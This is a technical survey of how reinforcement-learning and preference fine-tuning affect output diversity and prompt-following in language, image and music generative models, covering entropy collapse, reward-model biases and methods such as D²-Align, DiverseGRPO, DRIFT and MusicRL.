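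The clearest evidence of a new skill comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on a small set of rules for rewriting strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single symbol. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the model's 256-token limit, so it had to find shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

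Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check each step. The model first became better at single steps, then began to combine them. For example, given rules that reduce "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it learned to reduce "bae" directly to "a". Combined steps became more common than single steps after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter experiment would have missed much of the change.

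SFT on the model's own successful attempts improved results faster at first but then levelled off. SFT imitates everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid steps. GRPO also learns from failures. If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, GRPO makes it less likely because it is more common among the failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to simplify logical circuits. The model rarely found them in 1,024 attempts before this training, but found them within 16 afterward. The shortcuts also worked on a type of circuit that training had never required.

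By 2026, the dispute is mainly about what conditions allow training to add new strategies. Reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never produces, but a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.3%, and a long training run makes far more than 1,024 attempts. In the rewriting task, success also depended on base training that taught the right component steps. Yue and colleagues' results remain good evidence that common training recipes can reduce the number of problems a model can solve. The later results show that this isn't a fixed limit of reinforcement learning, but they do not show that training preserves variety, since a model can learn a shortcut and abandon older methods.

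### Falling entropy and rising reward

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, and is zero when one token has all the probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it while training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between test performance R and entropy H:

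R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With illustrative values of 0.1 and 0.6, lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises performance from 0.33 to 0.44, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only another 0.06. Performance reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

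Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also earn above-average rewards, and rises when rare tokens do. The first effect outweighed the second throughout training, so the models became steadily more certain. If the fitted curve held everywhere, extra training would bring almost no improvement once entropy reached zero.

However, the ceiling applies to a particular way of training. Cui and colleagues limited updates on the tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy. This improved average results over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one, according to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the verl training library. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns.

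The curve also doesn't prove that low entropy stops progress. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings, with some researchers trying to prevent entropy collapse and others associating lower entropy with better performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports some runs that made useful improvements at low entropy, and others in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. Yue and colleagues tested the link more directly by raising a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so adding randomness to token choices did not recover all the lost solutions.

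### When one strategy takes over

Huang and colleagues' October 2026 study looks for losses at the level of whole solution strategies. They define a strategy by how solutions respond to training. Let Uᵢ be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make solution i more likely. The coupling between two solutions is then

Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

If the coupling between two solutions is positive, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely. Two solutions are neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with all other sampled solutions are nearly the same. A strategy is a set of solutions with identical neighbours. On MATH500 problems, these sets largely matched the methods that another language model identified, such as different ways to prove the same result.

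Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two related algorithms will probably concentrate almost all probability on one strategy per problem. Their second theorem is that higher accuracy across a varied test set requires more usable strategies. Together, the theorems predict that training will eventually reduce the accuracy it has gained. The second theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show when this will happen. It also applies only to problems with a wide range of possible answers, which excludes tests like GPQA, where each science question has four options.

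In experiments by Huang and colleagues, several ordinary training runs improved and then abruptly lost accuracy. A warning index, which measures how closely the training signals from different attempts align, rose before the drops. The researchers also probed the models with prompts and found that other strategies had become harder to elicit, which is worse for users than a change in the default method.

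The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model hints about four different methods for each training problem and holds back methods that gain probability faster than the others. On AIME 2026, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, from 43.3% with GRPO. Adding the hints to GRPO without the balancing left accuracy at 43.3%, so the hints alone do not explain the gain. The 13-point difference is only four problems out of 30, but it grew to about 33 points with 128 attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that preserving several strategies can make more problems solvable.

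### A few token choices, many different solutions

Large changes in a model's solutions can come from small changes in its token probabilities. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. At each position in a trained version's answers, they measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the original model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for a version trained with DAPO.

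They then swapped tokens between models at the positions where the probabilities differed most. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer with SimpleRL's tokens raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, about the same as SimpleRL's. Replacing about 29 tokens in SimpleRL's answers with the base model's tokens removed the gain. DAPO had improved the model more, and matching its accuracy of about 44% took 280 replacements. Most of the tokens that the trained models favored at these positions were already among the base model's three most likely, so training had mainly changed which plausible continuation ranked first.

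Training can greatly reduce a model's variety while changing only a few tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten points where the model chooses between two equally likely directions, for a total of 1,024 possible paths. If training makes one direction 95% likely at each point, 99% of the token positions stay the same, but the effective number of paths falls to 2.7.

SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and it more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1, whose style differs from Qwen's, while reinforcement learning used Qwen's own answers. SFT on Qwen's own correct answers would probably have changed fewer positions.

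### When fewer strategies are enough

For someone who wants one answer to a routine problem, a model with one reliable method is better than a model with five unreliable ones. High pass@k may not help this user. In the earlier example, the base model solves nearly every problem at least once in 100 attempts, but on the harder half only about three attempts per problem are right. Without a way to recognise them, the user would probably choose a wrong answer, and taking a vote among the attempts would probably give a wrong answer too.

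A reliable checker makes those rare successes useful. Tests can pick out one working program from hundreds of failures, and a proof checker can do the same for proofs. Variety also matters in a search that builds on partial solutions, because attempts that share an unsuitable approach tend to fail together. It matters for later training too, because if a model no longer produces the only approach that works on a problem, GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce.

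## What happens to the variety of image models, and to their obedience?

Image generators can learn from predictions of human taste or from automatic checks, such as whether a picture shows four clocks or spells a sign correctly. Researchers have trained the same generators both ways, and training on taste has usually made pictures more alike and often made models worse at drawing anything dark, plain or ugly on request. Training on automatic checks has made models much better at what the checks test, with less obvious damage elsewhere.

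### How a score trains the denoising steps

DDPO, a method that Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chain of denoising decisions on the reward for the finished picture. To pass that reward back to the earlier steps, it needs to know how probable each step was. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, write a step as

next picture = μ + σ · √Δt · ε

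where μ is the model's prediction for the next picture, ε is fresh random noise, σ is the noise level and Δt is the length of the step. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the step is −‖next picture − μ‖² / (2σ²Δt). Training therefore moves μ towards the noisy pictures that happened to lead to high scores, and away from those that led to low ones.

Flow-GRPO applies this idea to flow models, using GRPO's comparisons within a group. Denoising is slow, so its developers, Liu and colleagues, use only 10 steps per picture in training and the usual 40 afterwards. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers had followed it by March 2026.

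Developers can do without step probabilities by following the reward model's gradient directly or by using Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for pairs of images. The gradient method uses a lot of memory, especially for video. Some versions of it save time by estimating the finished picture from a partly denoised one, but the estimate is poor when much noise remains.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also brings GRPO to image models, compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The target was a higher score from HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. DanceGRPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.357 for direct gradients, 0.297 for DDPO and only 0.241 for DPO. A method that raises a score efficiently can also be quick to exploit flaws in the reward model. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the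 Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of pushing a reward too far: semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse.

### Imitating selected pictures

Supervised tuning can also make pictures more attractive. *Emu* (2023) describes a model trained on 1.1 billion images with text and then fine-tuned on a few thousand hand-picked ones. The paper reports much better-looking pictures and no loss in the range of concepts the model could draw. The *DiT-Air* (2025) team used 1,033 pairs, chosen partly for variety in objects and styles. But a model that keeps its range of concepts, which is closer to across-prompt diversity, can still draw nearly the same dog every time someone asks for one.

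Selecting images by score also introduces the scoring model's preferences. The DiT-Air team first filtered their images with two aesthetic models, including the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which is widely used to choose training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined what this predictor had selected for a dataset of about 1.2 billion images. The predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Among some 330,000 artworks, it gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. A model that imitates images chosen this way will learn some of the predictor's preferences, but imitation doesn't reward it for going beyond the examples. Reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model in the same direction for as long as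 the score rises.

One direct comparison seems to favour reinforcement learning. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained the image model FLUX to draw people with different faces. Reinforcement learning reached 98.6% on a measure of unique faces. A supervised version, which repeatedly imitated the highest-scoring picture in each group, reached 73.0% and took more than twice as long. However, the reinforcement learning reward included a bonus for faces that differed across the group, which the supervised version could not use because it learned from one picture at a time. The result shows that reinforcement learning can increase variety when the reward includes a bonus for it, but we can infer little from it about ordinary preference training.

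The clearest evidence on variety comes from testing one model before and after preference training. Tan and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts and computed the Vendi score, the effective number of different pictures, from the features of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. FLUX.1 dev scored 5.1 before Flow-GRPO training on a preference reward and 2.8 afterwards. Their survey of finished models fits this pattern. SDXL, which had no preference training, scored 8.5, while Qwen-Image, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning, scored 2.8. Those two models also differ in data and design, so preference training may not explain the whole gap. The before-and-after test did not include supervised training on selected images, so it can't show how much that would have reduced FLUX's variety.

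### What image reward models prefer

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows an oily, over-rendered picture that a trained model made for a prompt asking for minimalism. A person scores it low, but HPS-v2.1 scores it high. When the researchers add "realistic" to the prompt, the score for the same picture falls.

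The reward model makes this mistake because its score mixes fit to the prompt with general appeal. HPS-v2.1 turns the picture and the prompt into embeddings and measures the angle between them, but its developers adjusted both embeddings to predict which pictures people choose. A picture with enough general appeal can therefore score well even if it ignores the prompt.

Other tests have found more specific preferences:

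- **Light and detail.** *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. A model trained on it to fill in missing parts of images exaggerated all three. Combining several reward models gave more balanced results.
- **Faces.** For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers made 16,000 edited images of faces and scored them with seven models. The bias towards attractive faces persisted whatever the caption. It was weaker in ImageReward, whose raters had instructions that put the least weight on personal taste.
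- **Race.** *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes what happens when a program optimises pictures for HPS or ImageReward. Pictures of people from various groups converge on White subjects.

Reward models also penalise unattractive pictures that users explicitly request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four effects that rating guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They then had each reward model score two pictures against the altered prompt, one made from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. A larger model, whose judgments agreed closely with people's, had judged which picture fitted better. HPSv3 chose that picture only 38% of the time and HPS-v2.1 57%. CLIP, an image-text model that several reward models are built on, has no preference training and chose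 correctly 91% of the time. The reward models therefore had the means to understand the prompts, but preference training apparently taught them to give other things more weight. PickScore, at 85%, lost much less of this ability than HPSv3.

HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues trace such results partly to the training data. Nearly 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, and its developers kept only pairs with rater agreement above 95%. This removed the comparisons in which tastes differ, so a reward model trained on the rest can't learn that some people like a picture most people dislike.

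### Preference mode collapse

Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for what happens when a generator learns these biases: its pictures converge on a narrow, high-scoring style. To measure this, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of attribute:

- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits and specify age, ethnicity, gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network measures how similar the resulting faces are, so lower scores are better.
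- **Style.** The prompts name one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo. The program finds the real painting closest to each generated picture, estimates how much of a large collection the model could reach in this way, and divides by the result for a set of real paintings.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. The score is higher when the objects' positions overlap less between pictures made from the same prompt.
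- **Tone.** The prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up how widely the pictures vary in all three.

The researchers trained FLUX.1 dev on HPS-v2.1 with several methods, including their own, D²-Align. The last column shows scores on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Model | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal range | GenEval |
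|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage and more than half of its tonal range, but its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, the highest of any method.

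These are failures of control as well as losses of diversity. Each prompt specifies an attribute, so a model that follows its prompts produces varied pictures because the prompts vary. If "dimly lit" and "neon colours" both lead to the same bright, polished picture, the user can no longer choose the look. The scores measure control only indirectly, because they track how much the pictures vary and not whether each one matches its prompt. A model that drew neon pictures for the dim prompts and dim ones for the neon prompts would have the same tonal range as one that followed them correctly. The layout score instead compares pictures made from one prompt, so it measures per-prompt diversity.

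A user study also suggests that control declined. Twenty people judged which of five models best produced the requested variety. For tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3%, the original FLUX 26.7% and D²-Align 33.7%.

D²-Align changes the reward in two stages. First, with the generator frozen, the researchers learn a single direction b in the space of prompt embeddings. They add it to the prompt's embedding to get e₊, subtract it to get e₋, and combine the two:

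corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

Chen and colleagues first choose b so that the frozen generator's pictures score as highly as possible against the corrected prompt. In the second stage, they fix b and train the generator on the corrected score. They think the correction offsets the reward model's bias, much as adding "realistic" by hand did. It may also work by moving the target towards the kind of picture the generator made before training.

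Some of D²-Align's extra variety may come from gentler training. It trained the generator for 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods used 300, and its HPS-v2.1 score rose less, to 0.343. The correction still seems to matter, because the same method did worse on every measure without it.

### Constant entropy and disappearing variety

In language models, falling token entropy gives some warning that outputs are becoming less varied. Tan and colleagues found that the equivalent measure for flow models, the entropy of each denoising step, stayed constant during Flow-GRPO training even as the images became increasingly similar.

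The formula for a step explains why. The next picture is a draw from a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ²Δt, and the entropy of such a draw is

H = (d/2) · (1 + log(2πσ²Δt))

where d is the number of values that make up the noisy picture. The model's prediction μ does not appear in the formula. The noise schedule fixes σ and Δt in advance, so training can move the centre of each step but cannot change its spread. A language model has no such schedule, and training directly changes how widely its token probabilities are spread.

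A hypothetical model describes a picture with one number, its brightness, and generates it in a single step with a spread of 0.1. Before training, half of all starting noise leads to results centred on −5, a dark picture, and the other half to results centred on +5, a bright one. After training, all starting noise leads to results centred on +5. The spread is still 0.1, so the step's entropy is unchanged, even though the model no longer makes dark pictures.

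Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to policy gradients being mode-seeking. They show that each update moves the model towards its previous distribution multiplied by exp(advantage), and the next update starts from the result. If one kind of picture kept an advantage of +1 and another −1, an update that fully reached this target would multiply the ratio of the first kind to the second by e², or about 7.4, and three such updates would multiply it by about 400. Real updates are much smaller, but they compound in the same way. The narrowness of the target may explain the collapse better than the direction of the KL divergence does, as GX-Chen and colleagues argued for large generative models in general.

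The proposed remedy rewards variety in what the pictures show. The program decodes the noisy picture and the step's centre into ordinary images, passes both through a vision network, and measures how far apart their features are. Tan and colleagues call this measure perceptual entropy, and it rises when a step's noise leads to visibly different content. They multiply it by a weight λ and add it to the reward before comparing pictures within a group. Adding it to the training objective as a separate term instead made training unstable.

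The table shows results for FLUX.1 dev, trained on PickScore, another model of human preferences. The perceptual bonus used PickScore's vision network, while the last column measures variety with DINO features, so the bonus did not directly train the model on that measure.

| Training | PickScore | Effective number of pictures per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 5.1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.8 |
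| With a KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.6 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 2.7 |
| With perceptual entropy, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 4.1 |
| With perceptual entropy, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.4 |

As the theory predicts, the ordinary entropy bonus did not improve variety. At λ = 0.10, the perceptual bonus gave more variety and a higher PickScore than the KL penalty, while adding only about 1% to training time. It also made the model more varied than it had been before training. The model does not seem to have gained this variety by ignoring prompts, since CLIP's measure of how well pictures match their prompts also rose, from 0.388 to 0.401.

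These results partly support Liu and colleagues' claim that a KL penalty prevents collapse in Flow-GRPO. When they trained on preferences without the penalty, image quality did not fall, but visual diversity collapsed. They say that training with a well-chosen penalty can reach the same reward as training without one if it runs longer. At the single setting in the table, the penalty preserved some variety but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore.

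### Rewarding variety within a group

GRPO already generates several pictures for each prompt, so developers can compare them and reward the unusual ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, sort each group into clusters of similar pictures and give every picture a bonus proportional to

√(pictures in the group / pictures in its cluster)

In a group of 16, a picture that shares its cluster with 11 others has a value of 1.15, and one alone in its cluster has a value of 4. A rare side view of an elephant can therefore survive even if the reward model scores it no higher than the usual front view.

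DiverseGRPO also changes when the model has to stay close to its starting point. The early denoising steps settle a picture's overall structure, and the researchers found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. An ordinary KL penalty divides the distance between the old and new predictions by the step's variance, which is largest early on, so the penalty is weakest in the steps that affect diversity most. DiverseGRPO removes that division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so that training can still improve details in the later ones.

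With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ended up 18.8% more diverse than with Flow-GRPO, at almost the same PickScore. The researchers measured diversity with DreamSim, a network built to match human judgments of visual similarity. They left the KL penalty out of the Flow-GRPO baseline because it slows the gain in quality. The advantage would probably be smaller against a version with the penalty.

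*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIFT, a method that aims to protect variety in three ways. First, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together. Discarding the unusual pictures removes extreme scores that would otherwise pull the model sharply towards one kind of picture. Second, DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, most of it in the early steps. Third, it rewards pictures for differing from the rest of their group, and caps this reward so that the model gains nothing by making bizarre ones.

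The researchers offer a proof that this last reward leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't seem to hold, because by their formula the reward adds up to a bonus for the variety of the finished picture. Suppose one picture has an original reward of 1.00 and no bonus, and another has an original reward of 0.95 and a bonus of 0.10. The second now has the higher total, although the first had the higher original reward. The bonus can protect variety because it changes what the model is trained to maximise.

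The DRIFT study tested both methods with PickScore as the reward. It measured diversity with DreamSim and put the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Diversity, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 1.5 | Diversity, SD 3.5 Medium | Reward, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.748 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 0.741 |
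| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 0.913 |

DRIFT did better than DiverseGRPO on both diversity and reward, but it recovered only about half of the diversity that GRPO had removed from the older model and a third of that removed from the newer one. Both methods use DreamSim during training, so measuring with DreamSim probably overstates their diversity. DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT in one of the four settings, at 48.7 against 45.9.

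DRIFT is also the more compute-intensive of the two, since it generates twice as many pictures for each update. DiverseGRPO needs no extra pictures, but it has to measure the distances between pictures in each group and sort them into clusters. Developers who want to limit compute might prefer the perceptual bonus, though nobody has yet compared all three under the same conditions.

### Does the type of reward decide whether control improves?

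Rewards for accuracy can greatly improve control over what a picture contains. In Flow-GRPO's counting task the reward is

1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

so five clocks earn 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For lettering, the reward falls with each character that would need correcting. Training on such rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. Measures of image quality on a separate set of prompts hardly changed. The GenEval figure is less general than it looks, because the training prompts followed the same templates as the test and the same kind of automatic check supplied both the reward and the final score.

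Aesthetic rewards have had mixed effects on the same test. Xue and colleagues trained two models on HPS-v2.1, alone and together with a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the prompt:

| Model | GenEval before training | After HPS-v2.1 | After HPS-v2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.687 |

Training with the aesthetic reward alone made the weaker model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, more accurate and the stronger one, FLUX, less accurate. One plausible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that HPS-v2.1 rewards accuracy to some extent because people tend to prefer pictures that contain what the prompt describes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often gets the objects wrong, so it can raise its score by drawing them properly. FLUX usually gets them right already, so making pictures glossier is an easier way to raise its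 score.

Adding CLIP helped FLUX in Chen and colleagues' experiments too, but did not fully restore its GenEval score. The score reached 0.581 with DanceGRPO and 0.636 with Flow-GRPO, compared with 0.663 originally.

Even a model that counts well may not follow instructions about mood or appearance. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on both HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. When they asked for unattractive effects, about 64% of the images showed those effects no better than an ordinary picture did. They also asked for faces with particular emotions and used an image-text model to score how clearly each emotion appeared. Training lowered the score for anger from 0.51 to 0.27 and raised the score for happiness from 0.50 to 0.61. A FLUX version trained on a benchmark of complex instructions scored 0.49 for anger, and its score for fear rose from 0.50 to 0.63.

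Their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were more mixed. Training on PickScore made its pictures more conventionally attractive even when the prompt asked for the opposite, but did not cause a statistically detectable drop in how often it followed the unusual prompts. PickScore was also much better than HPSv3 at recognising pictures that followed these prompts, so the choice of reward model may matter more than whether it is meant to judge aesthetics. Training on GenEval improved results on these prompts only slightly, which suggests that skill at counting and placing objects transfers poorly to control over style.

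A model can make attractive images by default and still obey prompts that ask for something else. In the same tests, Google's Nano Banana scored higher on HPSv3 than most other models when given ordinary captions, and it departed furthest from that polished look when the prompt asked it to. Google has not released the model, so outsiders cannot tell which part of its training produced this result.

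## What does feedback training do to music models?

Music has few checks like those that improved control over images, such as counting clocks or reading the letters on a sign. A program can estimate whether a clip sounds like a slow waltz and whether it is free of hiss, but a clip can pass both tests and still be dull. Developers therefore rely heavily on predictions of what listeners will like, the kind of reward that made pictures more alike. Listeners clearly prefer the resulting models. There is much less evidence on variety, and most of it comes from small or specialised models.

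### What should a music reward measure?

People who type the same prompt may want different music. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) point out in *MusicRL* that "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. Listeners also disagree about finished clips. When the researchers judged 156 pairs of clips that users had already compared, they agreed with the users only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An earlier OpenAI project found agreement of 73% to 77% for text summaries.

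Music also has structure on several time scales, from rhythms that last a fraction of a second to forms that unfold over minutes or hours (Herremans and Roy, 2025, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*). Reward models usually work from much shorter excerpts. Audiobox Aesthetics, a Meta model that several projects use as a reward, was trained on people's ratings of ten-second excerpts, so its scores cannot reflect whether a theme returns two minutes later.

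Its scores also reflect particular tastes. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used it to predict how much people would enjoy various piano recordings. A Chopin waltz scored 7.60 out of 10 and a John Cage sonata for prepared piano scored 5.96. The researchers also played ten pieces through five sets of sampled instrument sounds, and the average score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60. Changing the piano sound therefore shifted the average by up to 1.25 points, about three quarters of the gap between the Chopin and the Cage.

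*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an open reward model, trained on about 17,500 human comparisons, that predicts 71% of people's choices in new pairs. On a large catalogue of human-made music, tracks with tags such as "happy", "folk" and "jazz" scored about 2 points higher than industrial and experimental ones, a big gap on a scale where most scores lie between −2 and 2. A generator trained to maximise this score may therefore drift towards cheerful folk music when the prompt leaves the style open.

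Early researchers wrote the reward by hand. In 2016 and 2017, Natasha Jaques and others tuned melody models with rules from music theory, such as staying in key, repeating motifs and not repeating one note too often. *Sequence Tutor*, their 2017 method, also penalised the model for departing from a network trained on real melodies. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, one aim was to keep the melodies diverse. Cideron and colleagues note that such rules can be incomplete or contradictory, and only approximate what people like.

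### MusicRL and 300,000 comparisons

MusicRL was the first project to tune a text-to-music model on human feedback at scale. Its starting point was Google's MusicLM, which produces audio as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Cideron and colleagues made three versions:

- **MusicRL-R** learned from two automatic rewards. One was the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the clip in MuLan, a network that links music with descriptions. The other predicted how people would rate the sound quality from 1 to 5.
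- **MusicRL-U** learned from the users of a public website, which offered two 20-second clips for each prompt and let the user award a trophy to one. The site gave no instructions about what to value. About 300,000 comparisons went into a Bradley-Terry reward model.
- **MusicRL-RU** started from MusicRL-R and then trained briefly on the users' reward.

Experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts. When ties are excluded, they preferred MusicRL-R to MusicLM in 83% of comparisons, MusicRL-U in 74% and MusicRL-RU in 87%. MusicRL-R won 65% of all its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%.

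The users' choices had little to do with either automatic reward. The clip they preferred had the better text match 51.6% of the time and the better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. The reward model trained on their choices reached 60% accuracy. Hiding the prompt from the model hardly changed its accuracy, but shortening the clips to 3–5 seconds lowered it to 56%. Users apparently responded to musical qualities that take time to emerge.

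This is bad for control because training on a reward that barely depends on the prompt does little to teach the model to follow the prompt. Training on the users' reward alone lowered MusicLM's text-match score slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, and training further on the same reward lowered it drastically. Image reward models create a similar problem when they score a polished picture above the plain one the user requested.

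Over-optimisation also set in quickly. The users' reward became unreliable after fewer than 2,000 training steps, whereas the automatic rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise. After 10,000 steps of training on sound quality alone, the clips began to score lower on the users' reward model. Cideron and colleagues chose when to stop each run partly by listening to the results, so the win rates come from models chosen before over-optimisation became serious.

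The researchers did not measure the diversity of the clips. They tracked the KL divergence from MusicLM as a sign of how much of the model's original ability remained, but KL is a poor substitute for a measure of diversity. A model can move far from its starting point and stay just as varied, or lose a rare style with very little increase in KL, as the fruit model did when it stopped answering "cherry".

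### MR-FlowDPO and steadier rhythm

Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FLOWDPO*, applied DPO to music models that use flow matching. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and scored each clip in three ways instead of asking people to compare them. CLAP, a network that links audio with text, measured text match, and Audiobox Aesthetics measured production quality. The third score, for musical consistency, came from a network trained to sort moments of music into 1,024 categories. A clip scored well if the network could confidently assign each moment to a category. Silence and noise could also score well, so the researchers set an upper limit on this score when selecting clips.

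They then paired clips so that the winner beat the loser on all three rewards, and by a large margin on at least one. The table shows what each reward contributed. Tempo variation is the standard deviation of estimated beats per minute across successive 3.33-second windows.

| Rewards used | Production quality | Text match | Tempo variation (lower is steadier) | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
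| None (starting model) | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text match | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text match and production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training on text match alone made the rhythm less steady, but the consistency reward made it steadier than it was before training. Steadiness suits most dance music and pop, but this measure would also penalize a ballad that deliberately slows down at the end. In a listening test against the starting model, the fully trained model's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with a margin of error of 12 points.

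### Does distance from real music mean less variety?

Fréchet audio distance, in the last column, compares a set of generated clips with a set of reference recordings. A network turns every clip into an embedding, and each set is summarised by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which describes how the embeddings spread around the mean. The distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

If the embedding were a single number, such as how bright the sound is, this would reduce to (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². Suppose the reference music has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

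| Generated music | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter, but just as varied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same brightness every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twice as varied | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The rise in distance from 0.78 to 1.76 shows that MR-FlowDPO's music moved away from the reference recordings, but not whether it became more or less varied. If a test uses only one clip per prompt, the distance also can't measure how much clips for the same prompt differ.

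In the TuneJury project, Kim and colleagues generated up to 32 candidates for each of 100 prompts and kept the one with the highest TuneJury score. For two of the four generators they tested, the chosen clips at first came closer to reference music as the number of candidates grew, then moved away again, on a measure that compares how clips fall into clusters. Yet with 32 candidates, the 100 chosen clips from these two generators were 39% and 66% more spread out than without selection. For the other two generators, the spread hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that selecting summaries with a reward model preserved diversity across prompts. Neither result involves training on the reward.

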